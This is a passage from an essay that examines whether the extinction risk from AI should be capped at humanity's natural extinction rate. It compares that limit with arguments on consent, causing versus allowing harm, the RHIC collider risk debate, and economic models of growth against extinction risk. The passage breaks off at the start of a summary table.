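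Adler's rule was also stricter. It allowed an addition of a fifth of the natural level, so if the natural extinction rate is 1 in a million per year, AI could add only 1 in 5 million. But his reason for choosing that fraction doesn't apply to extinction risk. Natural radiation varies from place to place, and people move to high ground, where cosmic rays are stronger, without considering the extra dose, which is some evidence that they don't mind differences of this size. All of humanity shares a single natural extinction rate, so nobody could ever move somewhere with a higher one.

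### The case for the rule

None of this shows that the natural rate is a bad limit. One serious argument for it is that people with very different values could agree to it. The usual vocabulary of existential risk depends on contested ideas about what a good future would be, as Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Nick Bostrom's original definition counts both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of sustainable human life without major technological progress as existential catastrophes, though most people would not group the two together. A limit on extinction alone avoids this dispute, because hardly anyone wants everybody to die.

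Unlike a standard based on the current risk from nuclear war, the natural rate doesn't rise when people build more weapons.

The rule also keeps humanity's prospects in proportion to what they were before. At a natural rate of *m* per year, with no other dangers, humanity can expect to last another 1/*m* years on average. If an AI system adds an extinction risk of *a* for one year, the average loss is

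*a* × (1/*m*) = *a*/*m* years

When the added risk equals the natural rate, each year of running AI shortens humanity's expected future by exactly one year. The natural-rate limit therefore has a meaning that an arbitrary small number lacks, because it caps this loss at one year. If the natural rate is 1 in a million, Russell's 1 in 100 million would shorten that future by under four days, and 1 in 10,000 would shorten it by a century.

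The risk seems trivial from one person's point of view. Someone with 40 years left loses, on average, about 21 minutes of life for each year that the extinction risk from AI is at a limit of 1 in a million. People already live with a natural risk of roughly that size, and it has no effect on where they live, whether they have children or how they save for old age.

These arguments don't fully fit together. Suppose humanity lived on a planet where natural disasters had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone each year. The formula would then let developers add another 1 in 1,000, because humanity could expect to last only about a thousand years. For a person with 40 years left, each year of that added risk would shorten their life by about two weeks on average, instead of 21 minutes. The limit would therefore protect people least from AI when they were already in the most danger. That makes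 sense only if we measure the harm by the length of humanity's future and give little weight to the people now alive.

The strongest reason for choosing the natural rate over some other small number depends on a view about the value of the far future. Cremer and Kemp think the strong form of this view, in which effects on the distant future usually decide what to do today, is uncommon among the public, though they don't claim this makes it wrong. People who agree on the limit may therefore have different reasons for it, which would lead them to different limits if the natural rate were higher.

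### Enduring a risk and accepting it

People can accept a risk only if they can refuse it. For nearly all of history nobody could do anything about asteroids, so living with the danger was not evidence of consent. Once astronomers could find asteroids and engineers could hope to deflect them, governments paid for both kinds of work, which suggests that people would rather not have the risk.

The evidence from spending is weaker than it looks, since the sums are modest and much of the concern is about asteroids that could destroy a city but not a species. A government that spends little to reduce a risk may not mind it much, or may never have thought seriously about it. Russell claims in his testimony that the human race finds a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction reasonable, but the spending does not show that anyone weighed that chance and reached that conclusion.

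Governments also spend more on risks they know how to reduce. Super-eruptions may well threaten humanity more than asteroids do, yet governments do little to prevent them because nobody knows how. This is a problem for the natural-rate limit, which treats every natural risk alike, whether or not anyone could have reduced it. A developer can avoid the whole risk from a new AI system by not building it. If the effort people should put into reducing a risk depends partly on how easily they can avoid it, the risk from AI should meet a much stricter standard than the risk from volcanoes.

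The natural extinction rate also depends partly on human choices. If Baum is right that a disaster's toll depends partly on the people it strikes, two civilisations facing the same natural hazards could have quite different extinction rates just because one had stocked shelters. Under the rule, the one that had not prepared could let its AI companies take greater risks.

### Deaths that nature causes anyway

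About 0.8 percent of the world's population, some 64 million people, die each year, most of them from disease and old age. No regulator would license a product that killed another 64 million a year on the grounds that it was no deadlier than nature. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out. Anyone who released it again would be a mass murderer, even if the new death toll only matched the old one.

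In *Fallacies of risk*, Hansson (2004) lists ten mistakes that he finds common in public debates about risk. They include the "fallacy of naturalness" and the "sheer size fallacy", which is concluding that people should accept a risk because it is smaller than another risk they already accept. Supporters of the natural-rate limit can make both mistakes at once if they argue that AI's extinction risk is acceptable because it is no bigger than a natural one.

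A supporter could answer that the comparison with a deadly product is unfair because 0.8 percent is an enormous risk and 1 in a million is a tiny one. That is right, but it gives up the appeal to nature. If a risk of 1 in a million is tolerable because it is small, it would be just as tolerable if asteroids did not exist, and the asteroid comparison only helps people picture a very small number.

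It also isn't obvious that an annual risk of 1 in a million is small enough to need no further defence. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to an average of 8,000 deaths per year. An industry that predictably killed 8,000 bystanders every year would be expected to justify those deaths, even though far more people die on the roads. At Russell's 1 in 100 million, the average is 80. Almost every year would pass with no deaths from this risk, so these averages would never appear in any statistics, as with Hansson's third chemical. They also leave out everyone who would have been born later if humanity had survived.

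Baum observes that humans are part of nature, made of the same atoms as everything else, so in one sense every catastrophe is natural, even one that people cause. The natural-rate limit depends on separating natural hazards from man-made ones, but a hazard's origin does not by itself determine how much of it people should tolerate.

### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

Most people think it is worse to start an avalanche that buries a village than to fail to put up fences that would have stopped one. Someone who holds this view won't think that an AI developer may impose a risk just because governments have left a natural risk of the same size in place, such as the risk from asteroids. Building a dangerous AI system is more like skiing on loose snow above the village than like failing to put up fences.

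The distinction between chosen and unchosen risks matters more in some moral theories than in others. Baum describes a common approach in which the best decision is the one with the greatest expected total well-being, counting everyone equally, present and future. The cause of a death doesn't affect this total, so a 1 in a million chance of extinction from AI is exactly as bad as the same chance from an asteroid.

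That approach does not support the natural-rate limit. Its formula also counts whatever good the AI system does, and it does not use the natural rate as a standard. A useless AI system that carried half the natural risk would fail the test, while a very useful one that carried ten times as much might pass. Someone who ignores the difference between causing and allowing harm therefore has no reason to treat the natural rate as a boundary, except as a convenient rule of thumb, and anyone who takes the difference seriously has a reason to set AI's limit below that rate.

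Philosophers disagree about whether causing harm is worse than allowing it. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results alone. Non-consequentialists who think causing harm is worse don't agree on how much worse. If imposing a risk were ten times as hard to justify as leaving one in place, a natural rate of 1 in a million would suggest a limit of 1 in 10 million for AI. Nobody has a method for measuring that factor, and people who share this view could easily choose 2 or 1,000.

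Arguing that natural risk is partly a result of human choices doesn't help the rule either. Governments decide how much to spend on telescopes and shelters, so they bear some responsibility for the natural risk that remains. But if that risk exists partly because they have neglected it, its size is a poor guide to how much risk developers may add.

### Who imposes the risk

Nobody chose the risk from asteroids or makes money from it, but a few companies and governments decide whether to build powerful AI systems. Their owners and staff stand to gain, and the rest of the world shares the risk without having agreed to it.

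The engineer Chauncey Starr brought the question of choice into the study of risk in 1969. Comparing accident statistics with estimates of benefit, he concluded that people will accept about a thousand times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from things imposed on them, such as electric power. If that were right, a tolerable risk for an AI researcher who had chosen the work might be a thousand times too high for a farmer who had never heard of it. But extinction would kill them both, so they can't have separate limits, and the shared limit has to be low enough for the farmer.

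A serious weakness of Starr's method is that it infers people's consent from the risks they currently put up with. Skiers may underestimate the danger, and households can't easily refuse electricity. Starr also suggested that people judge other risks against the death rate from disease. This takes nature as a standard, and the 0.8 percent example shows how uncomfortable that is. His distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks also doesn't separate AI from asteroids, since both are involuntary for nearly everyone. The difference between them depends on whether anybody is responsible for the risk.

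Hansson's own view, set out in his work on the ethics of risk, starts from responsibility. People have a right not to be put at risk by others, but it isn't absolute, because an absolute right would make ordinary life impossible. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic is a reasonable example. Every driver endangers other people, but nearly everyone benefits from transport and nearly everyone may drive. Frontier AI does not yet look like this. A farmer has no vote in the company training a system, can't train a rival one, and may not see any of the gains. The natural-rate limit would treat two systems with the same extinction risk identically, even if they differed completely in these respects.

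Getting everyone's consent is impossible. People not yet born can't be asked, and if everyone alive had to agree, one refusal among eight billion people would block any new technology, including aeroplanes, which occasionally crash onto people who never fly. Any workable form of consent has to go through governments or some other representative process, but a national government can consent only for its own citizens, and extinction would kill people in every country.

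Cremer and Kemp propose surveying public views on extinction and the far future, and having ordinary citizens deliberate, as a check on the experts. They borrow a definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that would be unlikely to result from picking people at random from the population. AI executives fit this definition, and so do the researchers who study existential risk, whose institutions have received hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it from a handful of billionaires. If Russell and a few colleagues chose a risk limit because it sounded reasonable, it would have little more authority than one a company chose, although it would be much harder for the company to meet.

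Some people have tried to treat man-made risks as if nobody were responsible for them. Weinberg suggested that nuclear accidents with severe enough consequences and an estimated probability below about 1 in a billion per year might count as acts of God. Under the American law on compensation for nuclear accidents, Congress would then pay for any damage beyond a fixed amount. This would change who paid for an accident, but people would still have designed and owned the reactor. The proposal is no use for extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

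### A limit that can only forbid

Supporters of the natural-rate limit can grant nearly all of these objections and still keep the limit, as long as they treat staying below it as necessary but not sufficient for an AI system to be permitted. In most countries a person must pass an eyesight test to get a driving licence, but passing isn't enough to earn one. In the same way, an AI system whose extinction risk exceeded the natural rate would be forbidden, and one below it would still need other reasons in its favour.

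On this reading, a product that kills as many people as nature does would not be permissible just because it is no worse than nature. The points about consent, causing harm and fairness also become further requirements instead of objections. Russell's statements fit either reading. When he says that the human race would accept a risk of about 1 in 100 million, he seems to mean that a risk that low would be enough, but when he asks companies to prove that they are below the figure, he could mean only that they may not go ahead without that proof.

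The weaker rule still needs a justification, and the usual one is consistency. If society pays to reduce an extinction risk of 1 in 100 million per year, the argument goes, it can't sensibly let somebody add a larger one. This doesn't mean society must allow a smaller one, since people can object to many small risks at once.

As it stands, the argument is incomplete. A man who buys a smoke alarm and then takes up skydiving has not contradicted himself, even if skydiving is far more likely to kill him than a fire, because he gets a good deal from skydiving and nothing from the fire risk. Refusing one risk doesn't commit anyone to refusing every larger one. Hansson calls the mistake of thinking it does the "converse sheer size fallacy" and lists it alongside the original sheer size fallacy.

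Consistency with past spending is easy to achieve. Suppose a government pays $100 million for a telescope survey that removes an extinction risk of 1 in 100 million per year for a century, or 1 in a million in total. That implies it values preventing extinction at $100 trillion or more. An AI system that added a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction could be consistent with the survey if it were worth at least $1 billion, which is not much for a large company. An industry worth $1 trillion a year could add a 1 in 100 chance of extinction every year and still be consistent with the government's spending. Few people would accept that conclusion. We can infer little from telescope budgets because they only set a minimum for what survival is worth to people.

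The difference between a skydiver and an AI developer repairs the argument. The skydiver risks his own life for his own enjoyment, while the developer puts other people at risk. The claim that a tolerable AI risk must be below the natural rate therefore depends on the same moral points that defeat the claim that being below it is enough. If imposing a risk takes more justification than leaving a natural one in place, and society already considers a natural risk of 1 in 100 million worth removing, then a developer who wants to add a larger risk needs either the consent of the people exposed or benefits that those people would think worth it.

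The reply therefore succeeds, but it establishes a strong presumption, not an absolute prohibition. A developer might overcome that presumption by showing that everyone would gain enormously and that most people wanted to take the chance. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, and a claim that the technology will be good for the economy would not meet it. The size of AI's benefits is a separate dispute.

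Reading the limit as a necessary condition also suits the available evidence. Humanity's long survival gives only upper bounds on the natural extinction rate, which can show that a system exceeds the limit but not that it stays within it. This is a problem if the limit is used to permit systems, but not if it is used only to rule them out. If Hubinger's forecast is right to within a factor of a hundred about the systems he has in mind, those systems would exceed the limit, so nobody has to decide yet whether a risk below the natural rate would be acceptable.

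### What remains to be done below the limit

If the limit can only rule risks out, we need another test for risks below it. In radiation protection, scientific advisers had recommended both a limit and a test of this kind by the 1950s. They said man-made sources should expose the population as a whole to no more than twice the natural background, and that any use of radiation, however small, should need adequate justification. Even with doses far below the cap, the X-ray machines that shops then used for fitting shoes could fail the second requirement while a hospital's X-ray machine met it.

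The duty to keep reducing a risk, which British nuclear regulators apply between their two levels, would be even more demanding. Suppose an AI system adds an extinction risk of 1 in 2 million per year, half of a natural rate of 1 in a million, and a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would halve the added risk. Removing a risk of 1 in 4 million per year would prevent an average of 2,000 deaths a year in a population of eight billion. American government agencies commonly value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so the safeguard would be worth about $20 billion a year and the duty would require the developer to buy it.

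On the same figures, a safeguard at that price would be worth buying if it reduced the risk by at least 1 in 80 million per year. Counting future generations would lower that threshold further, and so would the British rule, which can require a safeguard even when its cost exceeds its benefit. A company that could afford such safeguards would therefore still have a duty to add them, as long as any remained, even if its system's risk were already well below a natural-rate limit of 1 in a million.

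In practice, people tend to treat a limit as permission. A speed limit is only a maximum, and a careful driver goes well below it in fog, but most drivers on a clear road treat it as the speed to travel at. An acceptable level of risk appeals to industry for a similar reason. Technologies below the level, Fischhoff writes, "could go about their business" without worrying further about the risks they impose on others. A company that had spent billions getting its system under 1 in a million would be reluctant to accept that it still needed public consent and a reason to build the system.

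The law could reinforce that habit. Weinberg asked whether courts might refuse to hear claims about radiation doses below his level because nobody could prove the doses had done any harm. He thought the level for lawsuits could be higher than the one for regulators. An AI developer that met the natural-rate limit could ask courts for the same protection, and its case would look stronger, since an extinction risk that has not come true leaves no victims to sue. A legislature that wanted the limit to be only a necessary condition would have to state in law that meeting it is no defence.

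## Whether the limit is too strict or too loose

People who accept the limit only as a rule for forbidding systems still have to decide how high to set it. One way to judge a level is by its expected deaths, the yearly chance of extinction multiplied by the number of people alive. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is 8,200 deaths a year at 1 in a million and 82 at Russell's 1 in 100 million. At 1 in 10,000 it is 820,000 a year, more than malaria causes.

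These figures leave out disasters that some people would survive. If AI were a hundred times as likely to kill a billion people as to kill everyone, a system with an extinction risk of 1 in a million per year would cause another 100,000 expected deaths per year from these smaller disasters.

Whether 82 or 8,200 expected deaths is too many depends on what people get in return and whether we count people who haven't been born. Physicists faced both questions about 25 years ago, when a laboratory had to reassure the public that a new particle collider would not destroy the Earth.

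### The collider debate

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that a collision would create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would turn ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it consumed the planet. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, lists five conditions that this would require. Strange matter would have to be stable, some strangelets would have to carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to produce one. That strangelet would then have to survive its collisions with surrounding matter and fuse with nuclei in a runaway reaction. Physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing.

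Theory can be wrong, so two groups also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and some of those collisions resemble the ones in the collider. If they produced killer strangelets, the Moon would probably have been destroyed. A panel of four physicists from MIT and Yale used the Moon's survival to calculate upper bounds on the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth during its planned ten years. Their final bounds ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious their assumptions were. A group at CERN, the European physics laboratory, used the rate at which stars explode to calculate a main bound of 2 in 100 million.

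Both groups at first presented such bounds as enough reassurance. The Brookhaven panel's first draft included a bound of 1 in 10,000 and said it left "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN group wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Over 50 million ten-year runs, with a risk of 2 in 100 million per run, the Earth would more likely than not be destroyed. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the Brookhaven panel declared a catastrophe "firmly excluded" by theory and saw no reason to delay RHIC's start.

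Kent multiplied the risk bounds by the six billion people then alive to get expected deaths. The CERN group's main bound allowed up to 120, and the Brookhaven panel's most cautious one allowed up to 60,000. He thought the US government would plainly not have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 bystanders, and guessed that most people would set the limit at about ten deaths. He argued that because people are usually averse to risk, a gamble with everyone's life that averages 120 deaths is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

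Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. He was partly right, because the resulting figure of 120 expected deaths was an upper bound, and if current physics is right, the true risk was zero. But anyone who rejects the multiplication altogether has to hold that the death of everyone matters less than the sum of the individual deaths, and most people would say it matters more. The objection about upper bounds is also weaker for AI, because forecasters such as Hubinger estimate the risk itself, not just an upper bound.

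After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven panel removed its reassuring descriptions and wrote, "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit". The collider went ahead. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first draft.

The same bounds can test the natural-rate limit. Spread over ten years, the CERN group's bound of 2 in 100 million is 2 in a billion per year. Kent found that risk unacceptable, though it is only a fifth of what Russell's limit for AI would allow. The Brookhaven panel's most cautious bound works out at exactly 1 in a million per year.

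### Kent's limit

Kent derived his own limit from British rules on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed to a waste site until it fell below 1 in a million per year. Kent assumed that a typical accident would kill about five people. Killing six billion is about a billion times worse, so a consistent policy would allow an extinction risk only a billionth as large, or 1 in a quadrillion (10^15) per year. He thought the acceptable risk should be far lower still.

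This limit is a billion times stricter than 1 in a million, but it is sensitive to the assumptions used to derive it. The exposed group can number a few hundred people. If an accident killed 300, the same reasoning would give a limit sixty times looser. Nuclear waste is also among the most strictly regulated hazards, and governments tolerate far more deaths from road traffic. Kent showed that the collider bounds were inconsistent with one established policy, but a regulator who used traffic for comparison would reach a much looser limit.

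At Los Alamos in the 1940s, scientists considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said in a 1959 interview that he would have stopped the project if the chance had exceeded three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, believed Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, Compton's limit would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths, close to what a limit of 1 in a million per year would allow in a year today.

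### Nature as evidence and nature as a standard

Physicists could use the Moon's survival to estimate the risk from colliders because cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions there. Inferring a low natural extinction rate from humanity's long survival relies on the same reasoning and has the same limits. The Brookhaven panel set its bounds at the level where the Moon had a 37 percent chance of surviving. If it had rejected only levels that made survival less than 5 percent likely, the bounds would have been three times higher. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent examines the assumptions behind the comparison with cosmic rays and warns that in an argument about global catastrophe even a one in a million chance of error is "far from negligible".

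People involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven also discussed an "asteroid test", under which an experiment is acceptable if its extinction risk is smaller than the risk from asteroids. Kent put the chance of a strike by a 10 km asteroid at 1 in 100 million per year and allowed that only one in ten such strikes might kill everyone, which gave a limit of about 1 in a billion per year. A Brookhaven memo of February 2000 already considered versions of the test, so the idea behind Russell's rule is at least 25 years older than his testimony.

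The asteroid test sets how safe a particle collider must be, but it provides no evidence that the collider is safe. It would set the same limit even if the collider did things that cosmic rays have never done. For AI, only the standard is available, with no comparable evidence of safety from nature. The nearest natural parallel is the arrival of a more capable species among less capable ones, which was followed by the extinction of several of humanity's relatives.

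Kent rejected the asteroid test even as a standard, because the added risk would be easy to avoid and the natural risk might already be too high. He conceded that many thoughtful people find the test reasonable, but concluded that nobody could claim a consensus for it.

### Counting people not yet born

Kent's limit of 1 in 10^15 counts only people alive today. To include later generations, he supposed that humanity might last as long as the Earth stays habitable, about a billion years, with ten billion people at a time and lives of 100 years:

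10^10 people × 10^9 years ÷ 10^2 years per life = 10^17 lives

That is ten million times the present population, so he tightened the limit by the same factor, to 1 in 10^22 per year. He asked readers who doubt that future lives should count whether a disaster that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed nearly everyone and left the planet habitable. The immediate death tolls are almost equal, so anyone who answers yes is giving great weight to the people who would come afterwards.

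The environmental policy scholar Bruce Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, reached a similar range from moral duties. He quantified three obligations to future generations, the Fairness, Unfinished Business and Maintaining Options criteria, and each gave an acceptable extinction risk of at most 1 in 10^20. Read as a yearly limit, 1 in 10^20 is 100 trillion times stricter than 1 in a million.

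If the natural rate is 1 in a million per year, natural risk alone exceeds Tonn's standard by the same factor. Someone who accepts the standard should also find the risks from asteroids and volcanoes intolerable, and should want governments to spend heavily on removing them. In *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, Tonn and Stiefel (2014) asked what society should do when the risk is above the acceptable threshold, and noted how little research there was on the question.

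A looser limit would still greatly reduce the expected number of future lives. Raising the extinction rate from 1 in a million to 2 in a million per year halves humanity's expected future, from a million years to 500,000. If the population stayed at 8.2 billion and people lived for 80 years, about 51 trillion people would have been born in the lost half-million years. A single year of AI risk at 1 in a million shortens the expected future by one year, or about 100 million lives, compared with 8,200 expected deaths among people alive now. Counting future people therefore makes the expected loss of life about 12,500 times larger.

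This doesn't bring the limit down to Tonn's level, because an AI catastrophe can't take away years that humanity would have lost to natural hazards anyway. At a natural rate of 1 in a million a year, a permanent AI risk of 1 in 10 billion a year would shorten the expected future by about 100 years out of a million. Tightening the AI limit to 1 in 10^20 would save only about those 100 years. Kent's figure of 10^17 future lives likewise assumes that humanity learns to survive natural hazards for a billion years. If the natural rate stays at 1 in a million, the expected number is about 10^14, and his limit loosens to 1 in 10^19.

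The natural-rate limit is too loose for anyone who expects people to reduce the extinction risk from natural hazards. If telescopes, shelters and settlements on other planets cut that risk to 1 in a billion per year, humanity could expect to last a billion years without AI risk, but only about a million if AI kept adding a risk of 1 in a million per year.

### What people would get in return

The opposite complaint is that the limit ignores benefits. Kent accepted this as a partly fair criticism of his own limit. Even a physics experiment has some chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives, and that chance may not be small compared with 1 in 10^15. He added that benefits could justify taking a risk but never calling it negligible.

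In an online discussion about pausing AI, held before OpenAI released GPT-5, one participant thought a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from each new GPT model was acceptable given the benefits, which he expected to include a cure for ageing. He guessed that GPT-5 would carry about that much risk and was willing to have it released before a pause. Another participant called this "wild" because it meant 800,000 expected deaths from one model. If companies released 20 models a year at that risk, the total risk would be 1 in 500 per year.

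The amount people would pay for their own safety gives this view some support. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates that a typical American would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. At that rate, avoiding a 1 in a million chance is worth $10. An AI system that posed that risk each year would be worth having if it benefited the average American by more than $10 a year. Under Russell's limit, the figure is 10 cents. By this reasoning, a limit of 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to $1,000 a year, might be about right, and the stricter ones would forgo large gains.

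The same analysis also supports spending far more on safety. Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce AI's catastrophic risks is justified in most of his scenarios, even when he gives no weight to future generations. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) puts that at more than $310 billion a year for the United States, and says the optimal amount exceeds 20 percent of GDP in some scenarios.

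### Jones's model of growth and extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), an earlier paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, works out how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. Suppose that each year of running AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones calls the risk figures he tries "completely made up". A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1 percent risk of losing it is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of a year's consumption. The growth adds 10 percent, so another year of AI is worthwhile.

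As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth ÷ risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

How soon the ratio climbs from 6 to 10 depends on how fast the value of extra income falls as income rises, which economists measure with a number, *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much.

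With *γ* at 1, people should stop running AI only after consumption has risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years of 10 percent growth, over which the chance of extinction adds up to one in three. With *γ* at 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. With *γ* at 3, the accumulated risk when they should stop is 2 percent. If AI were twice as dangerous, at 2 percent per year, the balancing ratio would be 5. That is below today's ratio of 6, so people should not run AI at all.

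Jones also models a one-off gamble in which AI either kills everyone at the start or delivers its benefits safely. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and life expectancy of 200 instead of 100 | Unlimited income at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When *γ* is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth adds little. Longer lives can offset a risk of death more readily, because both the gain and the loss are in years of life. Most economists use values of *γ* above 1, and Jones finds the results at 1 unappealing. Even his lowest figure for tolerable extinction risk, 1.9 percent, equals the risk allowed over 19,000 years under a limit of 1 in a million per year.

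The tolerable risk also differs from person to person. With *γ* at 2, an American who consumes half the average should accept a total risk of about 11 percent in Jones's first model, while one who consumes twice the average should accept none. The same limit must apply to both, so somebody has to choose between them. Related growth models imply that societies also accept less risk as they grow richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes work by Jones and by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which a society that grows richer shifts its effort from growth to safety. If these models are right, the tolerable risk should fall over time, while a natural-rate limit would stay the same.

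### Why economists disagree by a factor of thousands

Growiec and Prettner (2025) studied the same trade-off in *The Economics of p(doom)* and found that much less risk is acceptable. They consider AI that takes over the main decisions in the economy and raises growth to 30 percent a year. With *γ* at 1.5, a planner acting for everyone should accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. (They write 0.0028 percent in the text, but their table gives the fraction 0.0028.) With *γ* at 2, the maximum falls to about 1 in 87,000, roughly 1/4,000 of Jones's 4.9 percent for the same *γ*.

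Most of the gap comes from how much better Growiec and Prettner assume life is than death. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. With *γ* at 2, that makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six for Jones. Jones takes his figure from standard estimates of what Americans will pay to avoid dying, so his limits have a firmer basis on this point. Growiec and Prettner warn that nobody knows whether the *γ* that describes a person's attitude to money also describes humanity's attitude to extinction.

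They also model a danger that grows as AI makes the economy richer, up to a maximum yearly risk. This maximum is the most comparable to the natural-rate limit, because both are yearly figures. The planner should accept a maximum of about 1 in 11,000 per year if *γ* is 1.5, and about 1 in 60 if *γ* is 1.

Both papers discount the future, so well-being counts for less the later it comes. Growiec and Prettner's main example uses 3 percent a year. At that rate, a year of life two centuries from now counts for about 1/400 of a year today. With *γ* at 1.5, the planner would then accept AI that was certain to kill everyone, provided it did so no sooner than 196 years after taking over, a choice that few people who care about later generations would agree with.

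Jones's formula makes it possible to drop ordinary discounting and allow only for the chance that nature ends humanity first. For unlimited income, no gain in lifespan and *γ* at 2, the largest acceptable one-off risk is

1/(1 + *v*) × *r*/(*r* + *g*)

where *v* is the value of a year of life (6), *g* is ordinary growth without AI (2 percent) and *r* is the discount rate. Putting the natural rate of 1 in a million in for *r* gives about 1 in 140,000. The result is so small because ordinary growth would bring people close to the same ceiling of well-being within a few centuries. AI would only save the wait, which is worth about seven years of life at the ceiling, and humanity would be staking an expected million years to gain them.

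If the natural rate is different, the acceptable one-off risk is still about seven times the yearly natural rate, or about twice that rate with *γ* at 3. This is a better argument for tying AI's limit to nature than any comparison with asteroids, because here the natural rate determines how much future there is to lose. But the argument applies only to people who value future generations equally, expect no other lasting dangers and count only gains in income.

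The result changes if AI lengthens lives. In Jones's example without discounting, AI permanently doubles life expectancy while the number of births stays the same, and a planner who wants the greatest total well-being should accept up to a 50 percent risk. That figure depends on the doubling being permanent. If ordinary medicine would have achieved the same doubling 200 years later, AI would add only those 200 years at double the population. If the expected future is a million years long, that gain would justify a risk of about 1 in 10,000.

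### Counting only people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves future generations out on purpose. He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", since everyone now alive is going to die anyway. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* explains his simplest model, in which successful AI gives people the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Someone with 40 years left gains on average as long as

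(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

where *p* is the chance that AI kills everyone. That holds for any *p* up to about 97 percent.

The 97 percent figure assumes that AI would cure ageing and that the only alternative is never to build it, so it should not be read as a recommended limit. Bostrom explains in a note at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set aside what would be best for humanity's survival. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom writes in *Full speed ahead* that the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

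Bostrom's fuller models include safety work that makes AI less dangerous over time, so the choice is between building it now and building it later. Mindplex puts deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year or 0.76 percent of the world's population. If a successful AI would have saved these people, a year's delay is worth it to people now alive only if it cuts the chance of extinction by at least about 0.76 percentage points. That is about 7,600 times the risk permitted by a limit of 1 in a million per year. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more.

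The case for accepting so much risk depends almost entirely on AI curing ageing. If AI made people richer but did not lengthen their lives, the 62 million would die whether or not it was delayed, and the living would lose only some economic growth by waiting.

### Repaying the risk by preventing other disasters

The participant who accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 per model thought AI could be allowed more risk if it prevented other catastrophes. However capable the AI is, preventing natural catastrophes can justify adding no more than the natural rate of extinction risk. If that rate is 1 in a million per year, an AI system that stopped every asteroid, eruption and natural plague but added a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year would cause a hundred times as many expected deaths as it prevented.

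When the risk from AI is one-off, the reductions in natural risk that offset it can add up over time. Removing all natural risk for a century would offset a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from AI. Halving natural risk for ever would double humanity's expected future, which on that measure alone would offset a 50 percent chance. But people are already reducing natural risks without advanced AI, for example by tracking asteroids, so the only benefit to count is that AI would protect humanity sooner. Waiting 50 years for safer AI exposes people to a natural extinction risk of 1 in 20,000. The wait is worth it if it reduces the one-off risk from AI by more than that, so natural hazards provide almost no reason to hurry.

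AI could offset more of its own risk by preventing man-made disasters than by preventing natural ones. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. He gave another 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers and 1 in 50 for the remaining man-made ones. Together with the natural hazards, these add up to about 9 percent. His estimate for AI was 1 in 10, so on his figures even an AI that eliminated every other danger would add slightly more risk than it removed.

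Those estimates are rough, and someone who thinks the risk from AI is 1 in 1,000 could reach the opposite conclusion. The claim also needs evidence that AI would reduce the other dangers. The participant in the online discussion doubted this himself. He thought AI was more likely to increase the risks of pandemics and other man-made disasters before it reduced them.

### The limits side by side

The table lists the limits with the number of expected deaths each would allow among 8.2 billion people.

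| Basis of the limit | Largest acceptable risk | Applies to | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
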